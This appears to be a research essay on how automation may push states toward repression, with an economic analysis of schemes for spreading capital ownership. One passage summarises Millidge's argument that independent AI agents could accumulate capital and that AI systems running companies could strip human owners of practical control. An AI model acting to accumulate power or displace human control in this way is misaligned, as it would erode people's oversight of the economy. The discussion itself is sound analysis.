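A state that redistributes can allow more automation. It taxes all income and spends the money on public services for workers, who lose access to them if they revolt. Each unit of spending is worth *α* to the workers. The tax rate that suits the owners best depends on labour's share of income, *s*:

(*α* − 2*s*)/(2*α* − 2*s*)

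If *α* is 4, the rate is 41% when workers receive 60% of all income, and it rises towards 50% as their share falls to zero. Wages give workers a reason not to revolt, and as wages shrink as a share of the economy, services have to replace them. Redistribution therefore becomes more expensive for the owners as automation advances.

Repression, by contrast, costs a fixed share of output, *R*, and reduces the chance of a successful revolt to a low level, *χ*, however angry the workers are. The owners pay for it out of capital income. Automation raises capital's share of output, so the burden on owners gets lighter. If *R* is 0.65, repression takes 93% of capital income when capital receives 70% of output, but only 65% when capital receives all of it. A state that represses also wants more automation than the market would produce, because it no longer has to worry about provoking a revolt.

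### The long run

Imagine that machines do essentially all the work. Under redistribution, owners keep half of output, and the regime survives each period with probability *α*/(2*β*), so on average they can expect a share of *α*/(4*β*). Under repression they keep 1 − *R*, with probability 1 − *χ*. Repression is the better choice for them if *β* is above

*β*(∞) = *α*/[4(1 − *χ*)(1 − *R*)]

In one of the paper's examples, *α* is 4, *R* is 0.65 and *χ* is 0.05, which puts the threshold at about 3.0. The temptation to revolt, *β*, is 3.25, so the owners eventually choose repression. The table compares their options under full automation and adds a case in which repression costs only a fifth of output.

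| Owners' choice | Share of output they keep | Chance of keeping it | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redistribution | 50% | 62% | 31% |
| Repression, *R* = 0.65 | 35% | 95% | 33% |
| Repression, *R* = 0.2 | 80% | 95% | 76% |

In the paper's example, the state redistributes at first because, while capital is scarce, owners receive too little of the economy's income to pay for repression. They switch to repression once the capital stock passes a critical level. The economy then grows more slowly, at about 4% per period in the long run, compared with 10% under continued redistribution, but owners accept this because they are much less likely to lose everything. Workers who live through the redistributive phase would see decent public services and little force, and might reasonably but wrongly expect that to continue.

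New kinds of work do not prevent the switch to repression. Acemoglu and colleagues extend the model so that firms can invent tasks for people as well as automate old ones. Firms invent fewer such tasks than would be good for the owners as a group, but even when the state corrects this, the threshold for repression is the same as before.

Acemoglu and colleagues chose these values to show the switch clearly, but a cost of 65% of output is enormous compared with the roughly 2.5% that the world spends on its armed forces. Even if *R* includes production lost through fear and disruption, a value closer to 0.2 seems more plausible, and at that value the owners' choice is no longer close. Acemoglu and colleagues also point out that AI may lower *R* by making surveillance cheaper, an effect they leave out of their main results.

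### When owners would back a coup

In Acemoglu and Robinson's older model, nobody can take the vote away once the elite has granted it. *Automation and Repression* drops that assumption. In an extension of the model, workers are the majority in a democracy and vote for the highest tax rate that the government can collect. The owners can accept the tax or back a coup and set up a repressive state. Under full automation, a coup is worth it to them if the maximum tax rate is above

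1 − (1 − *χ*)(1 − *R*)

With *R* at 0.65 and *χ* at 0.05, the tax limit is 67%, more than any democracy collects. If *R* falls to 0.2, the limit falls to 24%. Taxes in OECD countries average about a third of GDP, so repression that cheap would put many existing democracies above the limit. The comparison is loose because real taxes also pay for roads, courts and other things that owners value, whereas taxes in the model benefit only workers.

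In this model, the majority is also short-sighted. Voters who saw a coup coming might prefer to keep taxes just below the limit. But they would face a commitment problem of their own, because the owners would have to believe that the next government would be equally restrained. Even if the compromise succeeded, the majority's share would depend on the cost of repression rather than on what voters chose.

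### What arms would have to do

Acemoglu and colleagues do not discuss armed citizens or draw this conclusion themselves, but their formulas imply that people do not gain by becoming more willing to revolt, which is awkward for the proposal. A higher *β* makes redistribution riskier for the owners but leaves repression as safe as before, so it pushes the state towards repression. Weapons that only make an unrepressed population more dangerous would have the same effect.

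Arms help in this model only if they make repression less attractive, either by raising its cost, *R*, or by raising the chance that a revolt succeeds despite it, *χ*. The paper's example starts close to the threshold, so small changes would be enough. The state would go on redistributing if *R* rose from 65% to about 68%, or if *χ* rose from 5% to just over 12%. But if *R* were 20%, *χ* would have to exceed 61%. Whether armed citizens could succeed that often depends mostly on what determines the cost of repression by machines.

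The model covers only threats too strong for taxes and limits on automation to remove all risk of revolt, which in the long run means that *β* must be above *α*/2. Within this range, lasting redistribution also requires that *β* be no higher than the threshold for repression. Both conditions can hold only if (1 − *χ*)(1 − *R*) is below one half. With *χ* at 0.05, repression would have to cost more than 47% of output. A weaker threat might still lead to some redistribution, since owners could remove all risk of revolt with a smaller tax, but they would never give up more, in taxes and risk together, than repression would cost them.

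Oman seems to contradict this, because Eibl and Hertog found that its rulers responded to a serious threat with welfare. One explanation that fits the model is that the rebellion was expensive to defeat. Another is that the model makes rulers choose between force and welfare, while real governments can use both. Oman's rulers fought the rebels while building schools and clinics.

### What the model leaves out

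The model relies heavily on the assumption that repression always works equally well, so the chance of a successful revolt stays at *χ* whether workers are mildly resentful or desperate. If desperate people fought harder or in larger numbers, *χ* would rise with *β*, and a stronger threat might favour redistribution after all. The paper does not examine that case.

They also assume that the security forces obey. They say that repression needs an army and police "trained and willing to suppress citizen protests", but willingness never becomes a problem in the model. With human soldiers it often does, as Chenoweth and Stephan's study of nonviolent campaigns shows, so the assumption fits today's states rather badly. It would fit automated forces much better, which makes the model more relevant to advanced AI than to the time when it was written.

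The owners also act as a single group. They agree on how much to automate, share the cost of repression and never split into factions that look for allies among the workers. Historians who stress competition within the elite as a cause of reform would object. A divided elite might treat the population better, or its factions might fight each other.

None of the model's numbers are estimated from data, and the paper calls for systematic evidence on how automation affects politics. Governments in the historical cases it mentions responded differently. The Mexican state used repression when miners feared that machines would replace them, while the American authorities responded to the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943 by finding new ways to compensate workers. Brazil's government used both force and redistribution in response to land protests in the 1990s. The model gives a clear reason to expect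 automation to favour repression, but it can't show how strong that effect is compared with the other influences on a government's choice.

### If workers own capital

Workers in *Automation and Repression* own no capital and live on wages and public services, so the model can't directly show the effect of broad ownership. Acemoglu and Robinson's older model can, because its poor own some capital, though less than the rich. The smaller the gap in capital between rich and poor, the less the poor gain from a revolution, which would destroy part of the country's wealth, including some of their own.

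Their example is land reform in East Asia. South Korea redistributed half of its farmland under a 1949 reform, and Taiwan redistributed about a quarter between 1949 and 1953. Both governments feared that communism would spread from China. Both countries then became fairly equal but remained undemocratic for decades. In the model, once the poor can build up their own capital, inequality stops growing and the elite may never have to offer them the vote. Broad ownership made many Korean and Taiwanese farmers better off, but by this account it also relieved the pressure that might have given them political power sooner.

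The newer model does not include citizen ownership, but it can be extended to do so. In this extension, machines do all the work, citizens own half of them, and anyone who revolts forfeits their shares, just as workers in the original model forfeit their wages. The parameters *α*, *β* and *χ* stay at 4, 3.25 and 0.05, and repression costs a fifth of output, which the elite pays. The shares deter revolt as wages did, by giving people something to lose. A tax of about 32% is enough to remove the risk of revolt, and it leaves the elite with 34% of output. Repression would leave the elite with an expected 28.5%, as long as it respected the citizens' shares, so it would choose to redistribute. With the same costs and no citizen ownership, it would have chosen repression by a wide margin.

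But if repression also lets the elite cancel the citizens' shares, it would again give the elite 76% of output, and the elite would have no reason to redistribute.

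## How could ownership of automated capital be spread?

In that extension of the model, citizens began with half of all the machines. Americans outside the richest tenth of households hold only about an eighth of the shares that households own. In the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares*, households in the top half but outside the richest tenth held 11.4% in the second quarter of 2026. The Federal Reserve estimates that the bottom half held 1.1% a quarter earlier. These figures exclude shares in workplace pension plans, so they somewhat overstate the concentration.

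Net worth, which includes homes and subtracts debts, is less concentrated, but its concentration is also rising. The richest 1% held 31.7% of it in the third quarter of 2025, up from 30.8% a year before (Federal Reserve, *Share of Net Worth Held by the Top 1%*), while the bottom half held 2.5% (Federal Reserve, *Share of Net Worth Held by the Bottom 50%*). Beren (2026), in *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*, reports newer figures of 32.5% for the top 1%, the highest since records began in 1989, and 2.3% for the bottom half. All of these figures are estimates, because the Federal Reserve surveys households only every three years and projects their holdings forward in between (Federal Reserve, *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview*).

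Young people have the least to start with. CBS News' *These 18 million households now rank as the richest in the U.S* reports that the median household headed by someone under 35 had $33,000 in wealth in 2025, 23% less than in 2022 after inflation. The median for the richest tenth rose by 31%, to $3.6 million.

Proposals for spreading capital differ in who holds title to it, who votes the shares, what people receive and whether they can sell their stake.

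| Design | Who holds title | Who votes the shares | What people receive | Can they sell? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual accounts | Each account holder | Usually fund managers | The balance, from a set age | Yes, from that age |
| Universal basic capital | Each citizen, often through a pooled fund | Usually fund managers | Investment returns or withdrawals | Depends on the scheme |
| Social wealth fund | The state | The fund's managers | A dividend or public services | No |
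| Employee ownership | Workers, or a trust for them | Workers or a trustee | Profits, or a payout on leaving | Usually only on leaving |
| Global dividend | Companies or an international fund | Their shareholders or the fund's board | An equal payment worldwide | No |
| Birthright shares | Each citizen, for life | Citizens, directly or through a fund | Dividends | No |

### Accounts in each person's name

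A US tax law passed in July 2025 created individual investment accounts for children. The Treasury puts $1,000 into a "Trump Account" for every American child born from 2025 to 2028, and families can add up to $5,000 a year. The money goes into low-cost funds that track American shares, and the child normally can't withdraw any of it before the year they turn 18.

At a return of 5% a year after inflation, the government's $1,000 would grow to about $2,400 in 18 years. A family that also paid in $5,000 every year would have about $143,000. The scheme therefore gives every eligible child some capital but gives the largest tax advantage to families that already have money to save. It is also tiny, because with about 3.6 million births a year, the deposits total $3.6 billion, around 0.002% of household wealth.

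Berggruen and Gardels, in *Universal Basic Capital*, treat these accounts as an early example of the policy they propose, which would give everyone an ownership stake and not only a cash payment. They also cite a Californian programme that gives low-income pupils up to $1,500 for college. They base their case on Thomas Piketty's argument that wealth becomes more unequal when the return on capital exceeds the growth rate of the economy. A basic income moves some money from owners to everyone else each year, but the owners keep the assets and keep earning the higher return. Universal basic capital would let everyone earn that return. But this only helps people who can afford to leave their returns invested, and someone with no wage might have to live on them.

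Funding is a weak point of the plan. Several schemes that Berggruen and Gardels admire, including Australia's and Singapore's pension accounts, depend on contributions from wages, which advanced AI would shrink or eliminate. They acknowledge the problem and suggest a "data dividend", a tax on companies that profit from the public's data. Consultants estimated, based on 2021 figures, that a 1% tax on revenue from such data in California would have raised $434 million a year, or about $11 per Californian. AI has since enlarged the tax base, and the rate could be higher, but a state acting alone would risk driving companies away.

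Britain has already tried giving children capital. The government put at least £250 into a Child Trust Fund for most children born between September 2002 and January 2011, when a new government ended the payments to save money. Because the accounts belonged to the children, those who already had them kept them. But this ownership did not oblige the state to fund new accounts, and children born later got nothing.

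### Funds that hold capital in common

A social wealth fund is a publicly owned investment fund held on behalf of all citizens, which may pay them a dividend. The best known is Norway's, worth about $1.8 trillion. It pays no individual dividends, but the government spends part of the return through its ordinary budget. Managers at the central bank vote the fund's shares. In 2018, Matt Bruenig, who runs the left-wing think tank People's Policy Project, proposed an American fund that would give each adult one share. Holders would receive a yearly dividend but could not sell their share.

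AI companies have taken up the idea. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested in 2021 that large companies pay a yearly tax in shares worth 2.5% of their market value. A national fund would hold the shares for all adults. OpenAI's policy paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) called for a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, but left open how to finance it. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) listed sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI among possible responses to a severe disruption of the job market. Neither document committed the company that published it to giving up shares.

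The American government has gone further in acquiring shares than in distributing them. In February 2025, President Trump ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund, and that August the government agreed to take a stake of about a tenth in the chipmaker Intel. According to Intel's announcement, the government would have no seat on the board and would vote with the board on most matters. Any gains go to the Treasury, so citizens receive no dividend, and they have no say in how the shares are voted.

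### What a fund could pay

The yearly payment from a national fund depends on four numbers:

*D* = *sWr*/*N*

Here *s* is the fund's share of national capital, *W* is the value of that capital, *r* is the return the fund pays out and *N* is the number of people. McGeever's *Move over real estate, Wall St now drives US spending* reports that American households had a net worth of $196 trillion in the second quarter of 2026. A fund with a tenth of that would own $19.6 trillion and, at a 4% return after inflation, could pay out $784 billion a year, or about $2,300 for each of roughly 340 million people.

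| Fund's share of household wealth | Yearly payment at 4% | Yearly payment at 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2,300 | $3,500 |
| 25% | $5,800 | $8,600 |
| 50% | $11,500 | $17,300 |

Today, a fund would have to own about half of all household wealth for its dividend to approach a modest income. That wealth includes homes, which the fund would not buy, and shares make up only 34% of household assets. But advanced AI could raise both the value of capital and its return. If household wealth doubled and the fund owned a tenth of it, a 6% return would pay about $6,900 a person.

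Such a stake would take time to build but need not cost the government money. If every company issued new shares to the fund equal to 1% of its existing stock each year, the fund would own a tenth of each company in a little under eleven years. Existing shareholders would bear the cost, because they would own a smaller fraction of each company.

### Workers as owners, and a dividend for the world

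Employee ownership has a longer record than most of these designs. In a typical American employee stock ownership plan, a trust holds the shares and the company buys workers out when they leave. At private companies, the trustee votes on most matters, and workers direct the vote only on major decisions such as a merger. In 2018, Britain's Labour Party proposed a stronger version, in which large companies would move 1% of their shares a year into a workers' fund, up to 10%. Workers could not have sold the shares. They would have received up to £500 each a year in dividends, and the state would have received the rest. Sweden set up wage-earner funds in 1984, financed partly by a tax on profits, but the government elected in 1991 abolished them.

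Employee ownership reaches only employees, and advanced AI could leave companies with few of them. A company that used robots for most of its work could belong entirely to its staff and still have only a few hundred owners.

A global dividend, by contrast, aims to reach everyone. One version is the "windfall clause", which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. AI companies would promise to give away part of their profits if those profits ever reached something like 1% of world output. Shareholders would keep their ownership and their votes. A trillion dollars a year, shared equally, would come to about $120 per person, a large sum in the poorest countries but a small one in rich countries. Recipients would also struggle to enforce the promise, since most would have no vote in the company's home country and would live outside its courts' jurisdiction.

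The case for including foreigners is strong, because automation in one country could harm people in another. *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI* (Benzell and Ye, 2024) modelled 17 world regions and found that investors moved their money to the places that automated first. Countries with cheap labour and expensive capital adopted the technology later and grew more slowly in the meantime. In the simulation, China did not adopt the most advanced version until 2046. A fund that paid only Americans would do nothing for people in the countries left behind.

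### Basic income or basic capital?

The same simulation, published by Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, compares a basic income with a form of basic capital in the United States. In its main scenario, labour's share of income falls ten times as fast as it otherwise would, and capital's share rises from about 34% to 60% by 2060. US GDP in 2050 is 71% above the baseline according to the summary, or 75% according to the main text.

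The basic income was $5,000 a year. It made the bottom 76% of earners considerably better off whether the government paid for it with existing personal taxes, a higher income tax on top earners or a tax on consumption. It lowered GDP by about 2% to 3% by 2050. A tax on corporate profits made every group worse off if one country imposed it alone, because companies left. A levy on company shares might have the same problem.

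The basic capital policy did less well. Until 2030, people aged 21 to 35 received $500 a year, except for the top 4% of earners. To make them save more, the government also taxed their consumption and returned the money to them. The aim was to add about $50,000 to each young adult's savings, or $3 trillion in all. Low-skilled workers born between 1980 and 2009 gained, but GDP was 0.5% lower by 2050 and 5% lower by 2100. Higher taxes discouraged work, and people with more capital income worked less in middle age. The extra savings also barely raised American investment, because they were small compared with the world's supply of capital.

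The two policies differed too much in size for this result to show that basic income is better. The basic income paid $5,000 a year permanently, while the other policy paid younger adults a tenth as much for a few years and relied mainly on making them save their own money. It did not transfer shares from their current owners. Some of its cost also came from people working less, which would hardly matter in an economy that no longer needed their labour. Benzell and Ye left for later work the scenarios most relevant to advanced AI, in which capital receives 90% or more of income.

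### How capable would AI have to be?

Nayebi (2026), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, asks how productive AI must become before it can pay for a large transfer to everyone. The benchmark is 11% of GDP, enough for about $12,000 a year for each American adult. The money comes from the income earned by AI and other automated capital. Operating and compliance costs take a fraction *c* of that income, and the state captures a fraction *Θ* of what remains, through taxes or public ownership. If the transfer is a share *b* of GDP, the required productivity of AI on tasks that machines can do is proportional to

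[*b*/(*Θ*(1 − *c*))]⁰·⁶⁶

The calculation assumes that machines can do 42% of tasks and that people find no new tasks. With *c* at 60% and *Θ* at 14.5%, roughly the effective federal tax rate on American corporations, AI would have to be 5.6 times as productive as today's automation. That requirement would fall to 3.2 times if the state captured a third, and only to about 1.6 times if it captured everything. Nayebi therefore argues that moderate capture achieves most of what nationalisation would.

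The figure of 5.6 can't be right as it stands, because the state would be collecting 14.5% of the 40% left after costs. Even if automated capital earned all of GDP, that would yield only 5.8% of GDP, about half of what the transfer needs, and no improvement in AI could make up the difference. On these assumptions, the state would have to capture at least 27.5% of what is left after costs. If it captured one third, automated capital would still have to earn 83% of GDP.

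The error strengthens the paper's main argument that a government can't just wait for AI to become productive enough. It also gives a clearer reason for public ownership, since a state can collect income as a shareholder even where corporate taxes are low. Singapore's government, for instance, may spend up to half of the expected long-run return on its reserves, and Abu Dhabi has large state investment funds in a country with a 9% corporate tax.

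### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from a public fund since 1982. A 1976 constitutional amendment put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into the Alaska Permanent Fund and barred politicians from spending the principal. Politicians can still spend the earnings, which also fund the dividend. Residents own no part of the fund, so they have nothing to sell, and they have no vote on how it invests. They lose the dividend if they move away.

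For three decades the state calculated the dividend with a formula based on the fund's earnings over five years. In 2015 the dividend was $2,072. Oil prices had fallen sharply by then, and the state had no income tax to make up for the lost revenue. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, which left $1,022 a person. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled the next year that the formula did not entitle anyone to payment, because the legislature had to approve the money each year and the governor could veto it.

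| Year | Dividend |
|---|---|
| 2015 | $2,072 |
| 2016 | $1,022 |
| 2017 | $1,100 |
| 2018 | $1,600 |
| 2019 | $1,606 |
| 2020 | $992 |
| 2021 | $1,114 |
| 2022 | $3,284 |
| 2023 | $1,312 |
| 2024 | $1,702 |
| 2025 | $1,000 |

The payments for 2022 and 2024 included extra money for energy costs. Since 2018 the state has drawn about 5% of the fund's average value each year, and legislators decide how to split it between residents and public services. The old formula is still in statute and would have paid well over $3,000 in 2025.

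The dividend was popular, and in a 1999 advisory vote 83% of voters opposed spending some of the fund's earnings on government. That popularity delayed cuts to the dividend for years but did not prevent them once the state needed the money. The fund's principal, which the constitution protects, remained intact. To make a citizens' dividend equally secure, a government would have to put the payment itself in the constitution, which Alaska's legislators have repeatedly declined to do.

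### Vouchers in Russia and the Czech lands

From late 1992, Russia gave nearly 150 million citizens a voucher each, with a face value of 10,000 roubles. They could exchange it for shares in a state company, put it into an investment fund or sell it for cash. Many sold because inflation was wiping out their savings and few of them knew what a share might be worth. For a time, vouchers sold for less than $10.

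Workers and managers also had special rights to buy shares in their own companies, and together they acquired a majority at most companies. This made ownership look broad, but the managers controlled the workplace and often kept the shareholder register. They bought workers' shares cheaply, pressed workers to vote with management or issued new shares that diluted everyone else's. Many voucher funds failed or cheated their investors. Bernard Black, Reinier Kraakman and Anna Tarassova, lawyers who had worked on the reforms, concluded in 2000 that Russia had privatised its large companies before it had the means to stop insiders from looting them.

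Ownership in Russia became more concentrated when the state borrowed against its shares. In 1995 the government was short of money and took loans from a few well-connected banks, with its remaining stakes in major companies as collateral. It did not repay the loans, and the banks or their associates ended up with the shares after auctions that the banks had organised. One bank lent $170 million against 38% of Norilsk Nickel, one of the world's largest nickel producers. A fund that is allowed to borrow against its assets could lose them in the same way, even if no citizen sold a share.

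The Czech scheme closed off one of these routes. Citizens paid about a week's wages to register for a book of vouchers, which they could not sell to one another. But they could hand the vouchers to investment funds, which collected about 72% of all voucher points in the first wave of 1992. Viktor Kožený, a young Harvard graduate with no connection to the university's management company, attracted hundreds of thousands of people to his Harvard funds by promising ten times their money.

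Many of these investors lost their money even though they never sold. Fund managers and company bosses moved assets into businesses they owned, a practice Czechs called tunnelling. Kožený left for the Bahamas, and a Czech court later convicted him of fraud in his absence. Large Czech banks, in which the state still had big stakes, ran several of the other leading funds and also lent to the companies those funds owned. The managers of these funds had little reason to press a badly run company to improve when it was also the bank's customer.

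Russia's experience shows that broad ownership may not last if poor people can sell their shares immediately. The Czech ban on selling vouchers did not protect citizens who had handed control to a manager they could not supervise.

### Shares that nobody can sell

In *A Future for Socialism* (1994), the economist John Roemer designed a stock market to address the first of these problems. Every adult would receive an equal number of coupons, the only currency that could buy shares in large companies. People could swap one company's shares for another's and collect the dividends, but they could not exchange coupons or shares for cash, which would stop the rich from buying out the poor. When someone died, their holdings would return to the state, which would issue coupons to the next generation.

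Nobody has tried Roemer's scheme, but Alaska has something close to it, separate from the Permanent Fund. In 1971 Congress settled the land claims of Alaska's Indigenous peoples by transferring 44 million acres and nearly $1 billion, mostly to new corporations. Each eligible person alive at the time typically received 100 shares in a regional corporation and could vote for its board. Holders could not sell the shares or pledge them for a loan, and creditors could not seize them.

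The ban on sales was due to expire in 1991. Many Alaska Natives feared that outsiders would then buy the corporations and their land, so in 1987 Congress extended the ban indefinitely but let each corporation's shareholders vote to lift it. No regional corporation's shareholders have done so. For more than half a century, people who were often poor have kept assets that outsiders would have bought.

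Equality among shareholders has lasted less well. Shares pass by inheritance, so some people now have several hundred and others none. The original law also gave nothing to children born after 1971. A corporation can issue them shares, but only if existing shareholders agree to take a smaller portion of the dividends. Only some corporations have voted to do this.

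## Does owning a share of the economy give people power over it?

Shareholders in Alaska's Native corporations elect the boards, while residents who receive the Permanent Fund dividend get money but no control rights. Control rights let an owner decide what happens to an asset. An ordinary share carries both income and a vote, but companies can separate the two. Mark Zuckerberg owns roughly an eighth of Meta and casts about 60% of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. People who have income without control depend on the goodwill of whoever has control, and supporters of broad ownership want to end that dependence.

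### Owners who cannot control their managers

Even a share with full voting rights may give its owner little power. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means examined the 200 largest American companies outside finance. They judged that managers controlled 44% of these companies, which held 58% of the wealth of all 200, because no shareholder owned enough to dominate the rest. The largest shareholder in the Pennsylvania Railroad, for example, had about a third of 1% of the shares. Later researchers thought the count was too high, because founding families and banks sometimes had more influence than the records suggested, but few dispute that managers can gain control when ownership is widely spread.

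Suppose a shareholder believes that better managers would add $1 billion to a company's value. To replace the current ones, she has to investigate, find the other shareholders and pay for a campaign to win their votes. The managers know far more about the business and can defend themselves with the company's money. If she owns a millionth of the shares, she gains $1,000 by winning. The other owners get the rest without doing anything, so each waits for somebody else to act.

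A national fund with millions of beneficiaries makes this worse. If bad management lost 1% of a fund that held a tenth of American household wealth, the loss would total $196 billion but only about $580 a person, and one person's vote would almost never change who ran the fund. Citizens would also be a step further from the companies, because they would have to supervise the fund's managers, who would have to supervise the managers of thousands of firms.

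The fund might supervise those firms better than scattered shareholders do, since the owner of a tenth of a company gains a tenth of any increase in its value. But the fund's managers would then have the power that citizens lack. The American stock market has already moved in this direction. *Investing in influence* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2025) reports that institutional investors, such as pension and index funds, owned 6% of American shares in 1950 and 65% in 2017. By then three firms, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, held more than a fifth of the shares in the S&P 500.

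Bertrand and colleagues used donations from American companies' political committees to test whether investment firms gain political influence from shares they manage for other people. After an investor acquired more than 1% of a company, the company became 31% more likely to donate to a politician whom the investor also supported. The same pattern appeared when index funds bought shares only because the company had joined an index, so an existing political affinity probably doesn't explain it. The effect was larger when managers faced a contentious shareholder vote and might need the investor's support. Companies also gave less to politicians who mattered to their business, and their giving moved closer to that of the investor's employees.

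Donations are a small part of political influence, and the study does not measure harm to the funds' clients. But it suggests that whoever votes the shares can use them for their own political ends, probably without the clients noticing.

A shareholder who dislikes a company's managers can usually sell. If enough shareholders sell, the price falls and somebody may buy the company and replace the managers. Citizens with a stake in a national fund could not sell their stakes, and nobody could buy the fund to replace its managers. Russia's voucher privatization suggests that ownership stays broad only if sales are banned, but a ban prevents small owners from selling, which is the only action they can take alone.

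Citizens could instead vote the fund's shares themselves. Broadridge, the company that handles most shareholder voting in the United States, has found that individual investors vote only about 30% of their shares. If citizens owned 60% of a company and voted at that rate, they would cast 18% of all possible votes, and a founder with 20% would outvote them even if they all voted the same way. Citizens might do better by delegating their votes to competing organisations, such as unions or consumer groups, that they could leave at any time.

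### What happened to the landed aristocracy

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that owning capital would not preserve people's power even if humans began with all of it. His example is the European aristocracy. Before industrialisation, aristocrats owned most of the land, then the main form of capital, and ran the state. Factories and railways needed huge investments, which should have favoured existing owners. Yet within 100 to 200 years aristocrats had little power at best, and in many countries they lost it peacefully.

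Industrialisation changed what counted as capital. Landowners understood farming, but people who understood factories and mines could earn much higher returns. In principle, aristocrats could have bought a piece of every new venture, as an index fund tries to do with listed companies. Millidge doubts that anyone can do this in practice, because most growth comes from new firms that outsiders struggle to buy into, and many of those firms expand by reinvesting their own profits.

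Some value also goes to people who start with little capital. Owners could prevent this only by charging each tenant or borrower exactly what the asset was worth to him. Feudal landlords came close because harvests were fairly predictable. Later landlords didn't know how much a factory would earn on a given site, so industrialists kept the profit left after rent and reinvested it. Millidge expects independent AI agents to build up their own capital in the same way.

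The leak compounds as the economy grows. In a simple version of the argument, existing owners receive new wealth in proportion to what they already have, except for a fraction *k* that goes to newcomers. Once total wealth has grown by a factor *G*, the original owners' share has fallen to

1/*G*ᵏ

| Share of new wealth that leaks, *k* | Original owners' share after 1,000-fold growth | Growth in their own wealth |
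|---|---|---|
| 1% | 93% | 933-fold |
| 10% | 50% | 501-fold |
| 50% | 3% | 32-fold |

If only a small part of new value goes to newcomers, the original owners keep most of their share even if the economy grows a thousandfold. Millidge thinks that newcomers probably get more than half of new value today. If they get half, the original owners' share soon becomes marginal, though the owners become 32 times richer over the same expansion. As Millidge concedes, humans might live extremely well while losing control of the economy.

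Millidge's last mechanism is the separation of ownership from control that Berle and Means described. AI systems that ran companies would be faster and better informed than the companies' human shareholders, who could lose practical control long before they lost ownership.

The history fits the argument only in part. The historian W. D. Rubinstein found that more than half of Britain's richest men were still landowners until about 1880, a century after the first factories. Some landowners had profited from the new economy. The Duke of Bridgewater opened a canal in 1761 to carry coal from his own mines, and the Grosvenor family's fields became Mayfair and Belgravia. Cheap American grain then cut farm rents. Governments that answered to a larger electorate taxed inherited estates more heavily from 1894 and removed the House of Lords' veto in 1911. Prussia also industrialised rapidly, but its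 landed nobles kept much of their hold on the army and the state until 1918.

Dilution therefore explains some of the aristocracy's decline, and pressure from ordinary people explains much of the rest. If advanced AI removed that pressure, the owners of automated capital might keep their position much longer than the aristocrats did.

Readers on the forum LessWrong debated the analogy in comments on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others answered that this counts only the survivors. Nobles made up about 2% of Europe's population in the eighteenth century, and far fewer people live on inherited land today.

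Another commenter argued that aristocrats lost out because industrialists worked for themselves, whereas AI systems that reliably did what their owners wanted would have no competing interests. Such systems would solve Berle and Means's problem for someone who owns one and instructs it directly, but not for a citizen with one 340-millionth of a fund, because the fund's managers would instruct its AI systems.

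The law could also require every company to issue new shares to a fund each year, including companies founded after the fund. The fund would then automatically own part of any new industry, which no aristocrat could have arranged alone. Dilution is therefore a much stronger argument against giving people a fixed portfolio of today's shares than against a fund with a permanent claim on new ones.

Some writers fear the opposite outcome, in which all capital grows at about the same rate and today's distribution of wealth becomes permanent. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* discusses such a future, "with social mobility extinct". Neither outcome would help the bottom half of American households, whose small stake would shrink in the first and stay small in the second.

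### Owners who trade among themselves

Millidge is mainly concerned with AI agents that compete with human owners. *The benevolence of the butcher*, a forum post, considers human owners whose machines obey them. The title comes from Adam Smith's remark that we owe our dinner to the butcher's self-interest, not his kindness. If AI replaced all workers, owners would no longer have a selfish reason to provide for anyone else.

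In the post's hypothetical, 10,000 people own all the AI systems and robots. They could trade with one another, one owner's mines supplying another's factories, and leave everyone else to fend for themselves. An owner values customers for what they give in return, and people with no capital and no useful labour would have nothing to give. This is the reply to the common objection that companies need customers.

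One commenter replied that governments do not rely on benevolence when they tax companies, because they can use force. The rich also depend on the state, since nearly all of their wealth consists of legal titles that the police and courts enforce. AI that made soldiers and officials follow formal rules more reliably could therefore strengthen an elected government against the rich. The post's author answered that the present balance rests on mutual need, and that if this need ended, inertia would preserve institutions only for a while. The commenter is right that the technology does not automatically favour owners over governments, but obedient machines help voters only if the people giving the orders still answer to voters.

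If ordinary people owned half of the mines, power stations and data centres, the elite could not ignore them and would have to either trade with them or take their property. The scenario is therefore a good reason to spread ownership, although according to the post, shares are "just pieces of paper" if a handful of people control the machines.

### Would an elite respect everyone else's shares?

An elite's wealth depends on the same registers, contracts and courts as everyone else's. A government that cancels one group's shares makes other shareholders nervous, so all shareholders have some reason to defend the rules. AI systems might have a similar interest if they could own themselves and make contracts, as *Consider granting AIs freedom* suggests. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, treats continued human ownership as the default and predicts that it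 will produce significant income after wages disappear. But it assumes that only a small fraction of people will own the capital.

History supports this reassurance only up to a point, because rulers can take one group's property while protecting everyone else's. Between 1536 and 1540 Henry VIII closed hundreds of English monasteries and seized their land. He and his successors sold much of it to nobles and gentlemen, who then had a strong reason to defend their ownership of it. English property law survived even though the monasteries lost everything they owned. Most of the monks received a pension from the Crown.

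A government could easily single out a special class of citizens' shares, or a separate fund, for confiscation, as Henry VIII singled out the monasteries. Cancelling citizens' shares would be harder if they were legally identical to those of rich investors in the same companies. A ban on selling citizens' shares would stop the rich from buying them, but it would also make them different from ordinary shares, which might make them easier to confiscate.

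### Do shareholders vote differently?

People who own capital may also be more willing to vote to protect it. Finland provided a natural experiment in the 1990s, when three of 17 customer-owned local telephone companies became corporations listed on the stock market. *Stock Ownership and Political Behavior* (Kaustia, Knüpfer and Torstila, 2013) compared voting in the areas these three companies served with voting elsewhere. The conversions gave about 120,000 people their first listed shares but did not in themselves make them richer, because the shares replaced a stake they already had.

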